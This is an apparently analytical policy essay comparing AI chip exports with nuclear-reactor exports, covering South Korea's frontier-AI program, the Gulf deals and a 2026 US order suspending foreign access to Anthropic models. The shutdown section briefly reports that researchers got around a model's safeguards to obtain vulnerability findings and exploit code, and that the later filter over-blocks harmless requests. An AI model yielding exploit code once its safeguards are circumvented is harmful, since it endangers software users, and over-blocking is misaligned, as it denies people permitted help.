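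The history of oil might seem to support the seeding claim, because the producing countries eventually took control of their industries, often with engineers the foreign companies had trained. The Saudi government, for instance, had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980.

But Yew and colleagues point out that oil companies came to buy something the host country had, while AI companies come to sell something it lacks. A government that took over an oil field owned the oil and could sell it to anyone. If it took over an AI factory, it would own chips that fall behind within a few years and would have to go back to the same supplier for new ones. So people who run an AI factory could not gain from nationalization the way people in the oil industry could.

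### South Korea before the chip deal

South Korea is the best place to test whether chip buyers start to lobby for independence in AI, because it has both large chip importers and companies that train their own models.

The model companies began releasing large models about two years before Huang's campaign for sovereign AI. Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, released HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021. LG's AI laboratory and the messaging company Kakao followed with large models before the end of that year. Foreign hardware did help them, since Naver trained its model on Nvidia chips and LG and Kakao used Google's.

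Yew and colleagues trace the Korean effort to a complaint that OpenAI's GPT-4 had described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. But GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, nearly two years after HyperCLOVA, so the complaint can only have strengthened an existing effort.

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest for a national model trained from scratch. That month the new president, Lee Jae-myung, made Naver's head of AI research his senior adviser on AI and nominated the head of LG's AI laboratory, Bae Kyung-hoon, as science minister. The model companies had little need to lobby from outside, because two of their leading figures had joined the government.

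Four months later, on October 31, 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips: up to 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. About four-fifths were for companies, which planned to use many of them in factories, cars and robots. The contest was already under way, so the deal can't have caused it, though it could have made a larger program easier to imagine.

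### From a contest to a frontier program

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The science ministry launches the contest |
| August 2025 | It selects five teams |
| October 2025 | Nvidia agrees to supply more than 260,000 chips |
| January 2026 | The ministry drops Naver and NC AI |
| August 18, 2026 | LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advance; the ministry drops Motif |
| September 1, 2026 | The cabinet approves a budget proposal with money for a frontier model |
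| October 2, 2026 | The ministry presents the frontier program |
| December 2, 2026 | The National Assembly passes the budget |
| February 2027 | The ministry is due to choose two finalists |
| March 2027 | The frontier program is due to begin |

Korea's national AI model project originally aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models, according to Nam (2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry planned to eliminate competitors in stages and give those remaining more chips each time.

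It enforced the from-scratch rule strictly. Naver had trained large models for longer than any other Korean company, but it lost its place partly because its entry used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The startup Motif joined after that cut and lasted one round.

Motif's elimination was the most disputed. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company demanded the detailed scores. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, while experts awarded 35 and users 25, and officials said that Motif had done worse on usability. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) puts the gaps between the first and last teams at 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 from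 experts and 5 from users. A team could therefore lead on ability and still come last overall.

Even in a contest to build South Korea's most capable model, the judges gave a good deal of weight to whether companies and the public would find it useful. This suggests that future customers want a practical model, and if they formed a lobby, they may care more about a model that works well in Korean offices than about matching the best model in the world.

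By September the ministry had concluded that the contest would not close the gap with the leaders. Its vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the government and the companies both thought competition had entered a new phase since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. The ministry had considered whether to aim for a mid-tier model or one that could compete with the world's best. It asked the contest's teams, who replied that competing at the frontier would take a pooled effort on a different scale (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

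Under questioning in the National Assembly on October 6, Bae said he had proposed the frontier program himself and then discussed it with the president's office and the budget authorities. An opposition lawmaker demanded the minutes of the meetings, and Bae replied that some were not yet in order. 서 (2026) reported the exchange in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

This is the closest AI parallel to Sagan's model. Bae, a former head of an AI laboratory, proposed a much larger national program, and the companies that would build it told his ministry that it was necessary. But Bae had to defend the plan in public and get parliament to approve the funding, while Bhabha's successors needed only the prime minister's consent. Imports also did not create this lobby, since LG's laboratory was training large models well before the chip deal.

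The South Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in return for shares, possibly through a new company that brings the top developers together. Most of the money is for buying 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation. At the speed SK Telecom planned for the Blackwell chips that trained A.X K2, 10,000 chips would take a little over seven months to perform 10²⁶ operations, about fifty times as many as were used to train A.X K1. Vera Rubin chips are faster, so a run of that size might take only a few months.

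That puts South Korea near the line between exploring a frontier program and pursuing one, probably closer than any other country in CNAS's index. But Nam describes the goal as competing with the leading Chinese open models, which is less ambitious than matching the world's best. South Korea would also have to sustain the effort. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy center at Gachon University, recalled that the first contest had also aimed at the frontier of its day and warned that next year's frontier will be different. Another professor quoted in the article doubts that anyone will use the contest's models if the frontier program succeeds.

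### What the lobby asks for

A lobby created by imports may want more imports. Companies that resell chips, run data centers or use AI in factories gain from a steady supply of good foreign technology. Only companies that train models clearly gain from a national model. If the first group is larger, assistance creates more support for buying from the foreign supplier than for a national program.

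The requests Korean companies and experts made publicly in 2026 mostly fit this objection. Many come from the reactions to the budget in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

| Who | What they asked for | Does it need a frontier program? |
|---|---|---|
| The contest's remaining teams | Pooled resources to compete at the frontier | Yes |
| Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru | Government demand to get the market started | No |
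| Ko Byoung-chul, Keimyung University | Public agencies as first customers for Korean AI services; chips reserved for small companies and universities | No |
| Chae Hyo-geun, IT services association | More support for software; help for small companies to use existing AI services | No |
| Kim Kee-eung, KAIST, a science university | Support for young researchers and new technology | No |

Only the companies that train the largest models backed a frontier program, and they did so when the ministry asked. The others wanted customers, cheap computing time or research money. Some of these requests favor Korean products over foreign ones, but a Korean chatbot for a tax office doesn't have to match the best model in the world. One industry official told Nam that any frontier project should be linked to the earlier contest because companies had already committed so much to it. Such appeals to protect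 past investment often keep bureaucratic programs going once they have started.

The frontier program still got the money, so the budget favored the few companies that train models over the many that would rather use or sell AI. The science ministry will spend 9.4 trillion won on AI in 2027, about 85 percent more than in 2026. The September proposal allocated 5.6 trillion won of that to top-level models and technology, three times as much as to AI services and their use.

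Nvidia did even better. According to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026), the proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for the 10,000 chips and 800 billion won for training data. More than four-fifths of the money for Korea's independent frontier model would therefore go to computing equipment built around American chips. (That is about $285,000 per chip, so the sum presumably also covers servers, networking and perhaps more.) By comparison, the ministry planned to spend about 800 billion won on three large projects that include home-grown AI chips and data-center technology, along with AI for robots and factories.

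Procurement rules divide the market in the same way. The government wants independence in models, and two rules protect Korean developers from foreign ones. The contest excluded models with borrowed weights, and "AI for Everyone", a separate service that will offer chatbots to the whole population, must use Korean models. But the government accepts dependence on foreign chips for now. The 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone" also pays to rent computing power, which officials put at about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

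This weakens the objection, because in South Korea the importers and the model developers don't have to oppose each other. A frontier program requires large imports of chips, and many of the companies are on both sides, so a national program is one more source of business for them. SK Telecom is competing to build the national model, while another company in its group, SK hynix, sells Nvidia memory for its chips. KT, one of the winners of the "AI for Everyone" contract, has trained its own models and also has a large partnership with Microsoft. Naver, the biggest single buyer in the Nvidia deal, did not try to re-enter the national model contest after its elimination, but it still develops models.

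A government that wanted a secret bomb could not expect its reactor supplier to keep selling to it, so a utility that depended on foreign fuel could lose its supply if scientists persuaded the government to build one. A Korean company that buys Nvidia chips to train a frontier model faces no such penalty, since Nvidia would welcome the sale. The import lobby is therefore less of an obstacle to a frontier program than the nuclear comparison suggests, even where it does not want one.

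Unlike South Korea, most countries had no companies training large models before the vendors arrived. Where the main local interest is a telecom operator with an AI factory, the operator has little reason to pay for a model when it can fill its machines with other work. Most of the new projects CNAS counted are infrastructure, which fits this pattern. Buyers in these countries seem to be getting what they want. A seller worried about creating a rival should check whether the country already has a model developer, because chip sales strengthen that developer's case for a national program even when the other buyers don't care about one.

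Supporting a frontier model costs South Korean companies little while the state is paying, but the country's program will soon provide a better measure of what they want. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that the competition for frontier funding is open to newcomers as well as the contest's finalists, and that participating companies must match the government's investment with private money. If the large chip buyers put up trillions of won of their own, they want the model as well as the contracts. If they instead ask the ministry to lower the matching requirement, the demand for a frontier program probably comes mostly from the government.

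## Whether dependence on a supplier restrains national programs

Buying foreign reactors or chips may give a country skills and a lobby for its own program, but it also gives the supplier leverage over that country. Miller uses this leverage to explain why reactors have so rarely led to a bomb, even though they clearly make one easier to build. Governments that opposed the spread of weapons saw the danger early and attached inspections and conditions to what they sold. Miller suggests that the fear that reactors would lead to bombs was partly a self-defeating prophecy, because officials who believed it acted to prevent that outcome.

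If the same holds for AI, countries that depend on foreign suppliers should be less likely to start frontier programs, and a seller could discourage rivals by exporting more. Miller's statistics include too few weapons programs to show that dependence has this effect, so the argument relies on how the restraints work and on what happened in particular countries.

### Easier to watch and to punish

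A government that announces a power reactor invites suspicion, especially in a dangerous region. It then buys equipment abroad for years, and foreign intelligence agencies can follow the orders or even infiltrate the program. They also know which sites and scientists to watch. The NPT or the supplier usually requires safeguards as well. A secret weapons program alongside the reactors can still succeed, but outsiders are more likely to discover it in time to apply pressure.

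Reactors also increase the harm that pressure can do. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which run on enriched fuel. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear power stations when Miller wrote in 2017, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and companies from five countries designed and built most reactors. Eleven of the twelve fuel-producing countries and all five reactor-building countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If these suppliers caught a government seeking a bomb, they could cut off the fuel for its power stations. To make its own fuel, the government would need an enrichment plant, which would alarm the suppliers further.

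This gives the people who run reactors a reason to oppose building a bomb. Sagan named the nuclear energy establishment as a possible lobby for weapons, but Miller also quotes a later article in which Sagan and Steven Miller predict nearly the opposite. They expected the managers of successful nuclear power companies to want good relations with foreign suppliers and regulators, and so to cooperate with the rules against weapons. Both predictions could be right, since weapons scientists and electric utilities have different interests.

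The United States deliberately used its nuclear exports to restrain other countries' nuclear programs. Its National Security Council argued in a 1957 report that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would help win acceptance for safeguards. In 1978 the United States made its exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, whoever had supplied them, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. The Soviet Union also used fuel supplies to control its allies' programs.

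### South Korea, Taiwan and the covert route

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw one of its two army divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It also wanted American loans for its second power reactor and another reactor from Canada. In 1975 the United States and Canada made clear that South Korea would get neither if it bought the French plant, and American diplomats warned that the wider alliance was also at risk. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976.

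In 1976, evidence emerged that Taiwan was preparing to extract plutonium from the fuel of a Canadian-supplied research reactor much like India's CIRUS. Taiwan was building American power reactors at the time, and they needed American fuel. Under American pressure, it promised that year not to reprocess fuel, and it then dismantled its reprocessing equipment. It did not give up entirely, however, and in January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant left for the United States, and the US government made Taiwan shut down the research reactor.

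Miller counts five cases in the 1970s in which the United States opposed the sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology and at least partly got its way: South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. Pakistan still built a bomb, using centrifuges. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defense far more than Pakistan did, so the threat of losing the alliance may have mattered more than the threat of losing fuel and loans. Both had also begun their weapons programs before they started building power reactors. The seeding claim is about whether countries start programs, and dependence had not kept these two from starting theirs, though it later helped to stop them.

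A government can also avoid these restraints by doing without nuclear power. American intelligence learned of Israel's weapons program only some years after work began on its secret French-supplied reactor. North Korea started building a reactor in 1980. The United States spotted it in 1982, realized in 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium, and became convinced in 1989 that the country wanted a bomb. By 1992, when Washington had rallied other governments to act, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two weapons.

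In a 1983 report, the CIA found no weapons program in Iraq and judged that the country would need a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to be able to make a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, mostly in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

### Fuel runs out and chips do not

A chip supplier has similar leverage, but cutting off supply takes longer to do harm. Operators of nuclear power stations typically replace about a third of the fuel every year or two, so a cut-off soon threatens the electricity supply. Chips keep working after a cut-off, and the supplier can't recall them. Training a model takes months, so a government with enough chips could finish one before a cut-off did much harm.

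Chips do age, however. Some fail, their owners need spare parts and software updates, and newer generations do the same work with less electricity. Frontier models also take more and more compute to train. By outside estimates, OpenAI used nearly 50 times as much compute for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-4, so a cluster that could have trained GPT-4 in two months would need about eight years to train Astra. Better algorithms narrow that gap, but a country would still struggle to sustain a frontier program on old chips. A cut-off would hardly affect such a program in the first year but would hurt it more each year after that.

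Dependence on a supplier restrains a national program much more when a foreign company runs the data center. The company can refuse service to a customer immediately. It can also see how much of the data center each customer is using, and a customer that runs thousands of chips together for weeks is probably training a large model.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. American operators account for 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the investment value, which the paper uses as a rough measure of compute. Chinese operators account for 5 percent of the value, and operators from the host country for 11 percent. Among projects that reportedly involve AI, the American shares are 27 percent of projects and 56 percent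 of value.

The researchers could not identify the operator for the remaining 36 percent of the value, so the American share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. It is three-quarters of the value for which the operator is known. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest deals in the Gulf, and some governments underreport their computing projects.

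Richardson and colleagues describe foreign operators as "jurisdictional hooks". International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies wherever they work. Washington could therefore tell an American operator in Chile or Norway to keep records, check what customers do with their compute, or enforce a rule. Its actual control would depend on whether the company cooperated and what the host government would tolerate.

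A government that owns its data center no longer depends on a foreign operator, but it usually still depends on a foreign chip supplier. CNAS found that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in its index, and that about half of all infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed American partner. It concludes that countries building national data centers to escape American cloud companies only shift their dependence to another layer of American technology. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent in April 2026 to 37 percent in the August update, but some of these may well run on American chips too.

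A government that moves from rented cloud services to its own chips becomes harder for suppliers to restrain. An American cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, while Nvidia can only refuse future orders. The government remains dependent on its supplier, but it could ignore the supplier's wishes for a few years.

### The Gulf deals

The Gulf states are a good test because they have accepted more American conditions than most buyers. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) begins with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, the Abu Dhabi technology company, in April 2024. Because American officials worried about G42's ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies, Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement that both governments helped negotiate. G42 would keep Chinese customers out, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the terms.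 Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies.

A much larger project followed in May 2025, a campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power for AI data centers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 will build the campus and operate it with American companies, and that its compute is for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

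Saudi Arabia made its deals through Humain, an AI company that belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and has the crown prince as its chairman. Qatar came last. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out an agreement of November 23, 2026, for up to 300,000 chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.)

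| Deal | Who owns and runs it | Chips for the national company | Chips for American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE campus | G42 owns the site; American companies are to run the AI systems | Reportedly 100,000 a year | Reportedly 400,000 a year |
| Amazon and Humain | Amazon runs the cloud; the owner of the buildings is undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia and Humain | Humain owns and runs everything | 18,000 at first | None |
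| Qatar | American companies run their share; QAI is the national company | Up to 100,000 in all | Up to 200,000 in all |

American companies would control four-fifths of the chips in the UAE and two-thirds in Qatar, but none in Humain's own data centers. Chavez considers Humain's arrangement the one with the most national control. The figure for the UAE comes from reports of a preliminary agreement.

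Much less has arrived than the announcements suggest. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, nobody had disclosed an export license for Humain's first 18,000 chips. The following month, the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain and G42. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, 4 percent of the planned total, were due in 2026. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire item from November 17, still described them as due that year.

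War has complicated the plan. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named the campus as a possible target. According to The Straits Times, officials will probably spread later phases across the country and are considering air defenses and underground halls. G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

Smaller clusters may be arriving faster. The Oracle-run government cloud in Abu Dhabi is already working. Another local company, Aleria, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*, although that expansion includes a data center in the United States.

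### The American AI Exports Program

The US government has also set up a program to sell American AI abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invites groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American diplomats promote the chosen packages, and the sellers may also get faster license reviews and referrals for government financing. At least 51 percent of the hardware by value should normally be American. Companies in countries of concern, such as China, may not join, and the packages may not include their open-weight models.

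The call for proposals lets each group of companies decide who will own the chips, and the group only has to describe who will own and operate what. Unlike the Gulf deals, the call does not set a share for American customers.

The government received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026) and chose the first 33 in mid-November. A second phase, for single deals that need not cover every layer, was to open for applications on November 30 (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The program had therefore barely begun by the end of 2026, and a place on the list guarantees neither a license nor a buyer. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the program might simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so,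 it does little to increase either countries' dependence on their suppliers or their ambition to build their own frontier AI.

Under the program's rules, the company that owns a model must normally be at least 51 percent American. If the model's weights are open, it is enough for an American company to adapt and support it. A buyer of the standard package therefore gets a ready alternative to a national model. In exceptional cases, however, the Commerce Department can let a foreign "National Champion" supply the models for a package in its own country. Washington would then be promoting the buyer's national model along with American chips, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of restraining such models.

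### No published ban on training

Nuclear suppliers tried to keep their customers from building weapons through contracts, inspections and export rules that prohibited it. The published terms of the AI deals concern China and theft, and do not forbid customers to train a frontier model. The Qatar agreement covers physical security, remote access and checks on customers. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, Chavez expected the licenses to exclude Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States logs, audits and inspection rights.

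The licenses are not public, so one could contain a secret limit on training. This seems unlikely for Humain, since Saudi officials described its first 18,000 chips as dedicated to training national models. Amazon's separate project in Saudi Arabia is also meant for training large models.

National companies would own enough chips for a serious attempt at building frontier AI. At the speed per chip that SK Telecom planned for A.X K2, 18,000 chips would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. G42's reported yearly allotment of 100,000 chips would take about three weeks, and could match the compute used for GPT-6 Astra in about seven months. Larger clusters lose some efficiency, so the real times would be longer. If American inspectors noticed such a training run, they would have no published rule on which to base an objection.

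American officials can write export rules that target training. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports to make it harder for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips, including in data centers elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The department had confirmed in guidance in May that the license requirement for advanced chips applies to these companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

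According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, other foreign companies risk blacklisting if they train models for those parties and the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. None of these measures stops a Saudi or Emirati company from training a frontier model for its own government. The November rule also requires new licenses for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but the reason is the risk that chips sold there will end up in other countries.

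Private contracts come a little closer to a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic have long barred customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. That removes one shortcut, but a country can still train on its own data.

The UAE has behaved as one would expect if dependence gives suppliers only what they ask for. The United States wanted the country to break with Chinese technology companies, and G42 did so at some cost. Nobody is known to have asked the UAE to stop training models, and it continued, releasing Falcon-H1 and K2-V2 in 2025. Neither model was at the frontier, but money, talent and the small number of chips available at the time explain that at least as well as restraint does.

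A country that can build frontier AI openly does not need the covert route that Israel and North Korea took to nuclear weapons. South Korea, for example, announced its frontier AI program publicly and plans to run it on American chips.

### Whether a supplier could add the condition later

Buyers keep needing new chips, so the United States could still require them to limit AI training as a condition of future sales. It did something similar to India when it applied a 1978 safeguards condition to fuel for the Tarapur reactors, although it had promised to supply that fuel for thirty years. India refused the new condition, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

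A late condition therefore works only if other suppliers cooperate. American companies have a stronger position in the most advanced chips than they had in nuclear fuel, but Chavez expects China to improve its own chips and expand its cloud services abroad. A buyer that expects a Chinese alternative in a few years may decide to wait.

The Gulf states could also resist American pressure. South Korea was seeking American loans in 1975, whereas the UAE is now helping to pay for data centers in the United States. Chavez warns that such financing may give Gulf governments influence over American companies and even over export decisions. A threat to withhold chips is less believable when carrying it out would cost the supplier billions of dollars. However, the American order of June 2026 blocking access to an Anthropic model shows that Washington sometimes accepts such costs.

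### American chips and Chinese models

Supporters of exports often claim sales lock customers in. Engineers write programs for Nvidia's software, operators learn to maintain its machines, and changing suppliers means redoing much of that work. The executive order behind the exports program relies on a version of this idea, since it aims to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

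Critics reply that a customer can run Chinese models on American chips. The Emirati model K2-Think, for example, is based on Alibaba's Qwen and offered on Cerebras machines. Chinese models are not yet the usual base, however. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama, and Alibaba ranks fourth, behind Mistral and Google. The exports program keeps Chinese models out of its packages, but a customer that owns its chips can download one afterward.

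This kind of lock-in makes it harder for a country to switch away from Nvidia, but it does not discourage the country from training a model on Nvidia's chips. Free Chinese models further reduce American leverage, because a government that lost access to American models could use them instead. The Chinese models also reduce a country's need for its own frontier program, regardless of what its suppliers allow.

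## Whether cutting off supply creates the ambition

A supplier can restrain a customer only if it can cut off supply, and the risk of a cutoff gives the customer a reason to want its own source. On this view, countries build their own nuclear fuel plants or AI models mainly because foreign supply proved unreliable, and the help they received earlier matters much less. If so, stopping deliveries is more likely to create a rival than continuing them.

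### Nuclear suppliers change their terms

In 1975, the year after India's nuclear test, seven exporters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London to agree on common rules. These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published guidelines in 1978 that urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In March of that year the United States passed a law requiring safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities. The law also covered customers with existing contracts, who had about two years to accept the condition. Argentina, Brazil and India, which had not joined the NPT, refused to accept it.

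Argentina had relied on American enriched uranium for its research reactors. In November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the head of its atomic energy commission, announced that the country had secretly built an enrichment plant in Patagonia. Work had begun in 1978, and he explained it as a response to the American refusal to supply fuel. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but Argentina had wanted nuclear independence before 1978. In 1968 it chose a German power reactor that runs on natural uranium, partly to avoid needing American fuel, and around 1970 its scientists separated small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory.

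Brazil's supply became unreliable before the new rules. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran out of enrichment capacity and stopped guaranteeing fuel for reactors that Brazil was planning. A year later Brazil signed a deal with West Germany for up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil had wanted centrifuges, but the Netherlands, West Germany's partner in centrifuge enrichment, objected, so Brazil had to accept an unproven method. In the late 1970s the Brazilian navy started developing centrifuges outside safeguards, and in 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. Brazil's interest in centrifuges also predated its supply problems. Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who ran its research council, had ordered some from German scientists in the early 1950s.

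The cut-off can't have created India's ambition, because India had been able to extract plutonium for a decade before its test. But it did broaden the program. India finished its Canadian-designed reactors alone, expanded its heavy water production, and announced in 1986 that it too could enrich uranium.

A widely used list of weapons programs, by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, dates pursuit in both Argentina and Brazil from 1978, the year of the American law. The shared date fits the view that cut-offs create ambition, but it may mean only that both countries began enriching when supply tightened, because researchers infer pursuit partly from secret enrichment work. Neither country built a bomb, and in 1991 both accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. The cut-offs probably gave them a reason to make their own fuel sooner, and gave officials who already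 wanted independence a good argument for funding.

The same kind of pressure had the opposite effect on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection and could keep their supplies by giving up reprocessing. Brazil could not have restored its fuel guarantee in 1974 by changing its behavior, because the United States had no capacity left to sell. A customer threatened with a cutoff can choose to meet a clear condition, but one whose supply is interrupted for the supplier's own reasons mainly learns not to rely on that supplier.

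### Galileo

Allies may duplicate a service even if nobody has cut them off. The US military runs the satellite navigation system GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, argues that this possibility alone was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe paid for Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The paper considers AI a close parallel, because even a country's friends can never fully believe its assurances when it alone controls the service.

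Galileo is good evidence that reliable service doesn't remove the fear of losing it, but weaker evidence that this fear leads to something like a frontier program. European governments also wanted contracts for their space industry, which already knew how to build satellites and rockets. They approved the project in 2002 and it began service in 2016, but the delay mattered fairly little because people's needs for satellite positioning had not changed much. An AI model that took fourteen years to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished. Europeans also kept using GPS, and most phones now combine the two systems. The closest equivalent in AI is a dependable backup model, which need not match the best in the world.

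### The chip caps of January 2025

The American export rule of January 2025, known as the diffusion framework, let suppliers ship advanced chips to 18 allies without a license and set an unprecedented quota of computing power for most other countries, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could get almost nothing. A typical country's quota came to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, though a government could raise it by signing an agreement with Washington.

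Some countries in the middle group considered themselves close American allies and objected strongly. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before the caps and other main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. Any effect the caps had on national ambitions must therefore have come from their announcement.

That effect is hard to see in which countries are trying to build frontier models. Of the four that Chavez listed as training models aimed at the frontier, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among the trusted allies in Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*, and only India was in the middle group. If fear of chip quotas were the main cause, more of these programs would probably be in countries that faced quotas. However, the trusted allies are also mostly rich countries with many engineers, and they may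 have noticed that the United States could later move them to a different group.

Broader unease about American policy was growing. In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, published in February 2026, Chavez wrote that many governments were hedging against the chance that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. He had counted about 40 sovereign AI projects in 2024 and nearly 130 by January 2026. The American offer of "sovereign" AI gave customers control over how they used the technology, but no guarantee that they would keep access to it. When the Commerce Department sought companies' advice on its exports program, several asked what would happen if the US government withdrew a service after the sale.

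### The shutdown of June 2026

Four months later, the US government did withdraw one. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

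On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

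The June letter had a new legal basis. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. The letter treated such use as an export and required a license for every foreign person, whatever their country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

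On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, along with their foreign employees, but only for Mythos. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Its new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Mythos returned at first only to approved American organizations, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

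Anthropic disputed the reason for the order from the start. It said every other model it tested, including small and older ones, could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, foreign users lost access to Fable over an exploit that many other models could produce.

Most customers could switch to an older Claude model within minutes, so the direct harm was limited, but the way the decision was made alarmed other governments. The Commerce Department published no criteria and at first exempted no allies, so Germany and Japan, which had been allowed to buy unlimited chips under the diffusion framework, lost access along with everyone else. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington hardly considered these allies. In his view, it was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool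 available. This resembles Brazil's experience in 1974, in that a foreign government could not have kept Fable by changing its behavior.

### What governments said and what they paid for

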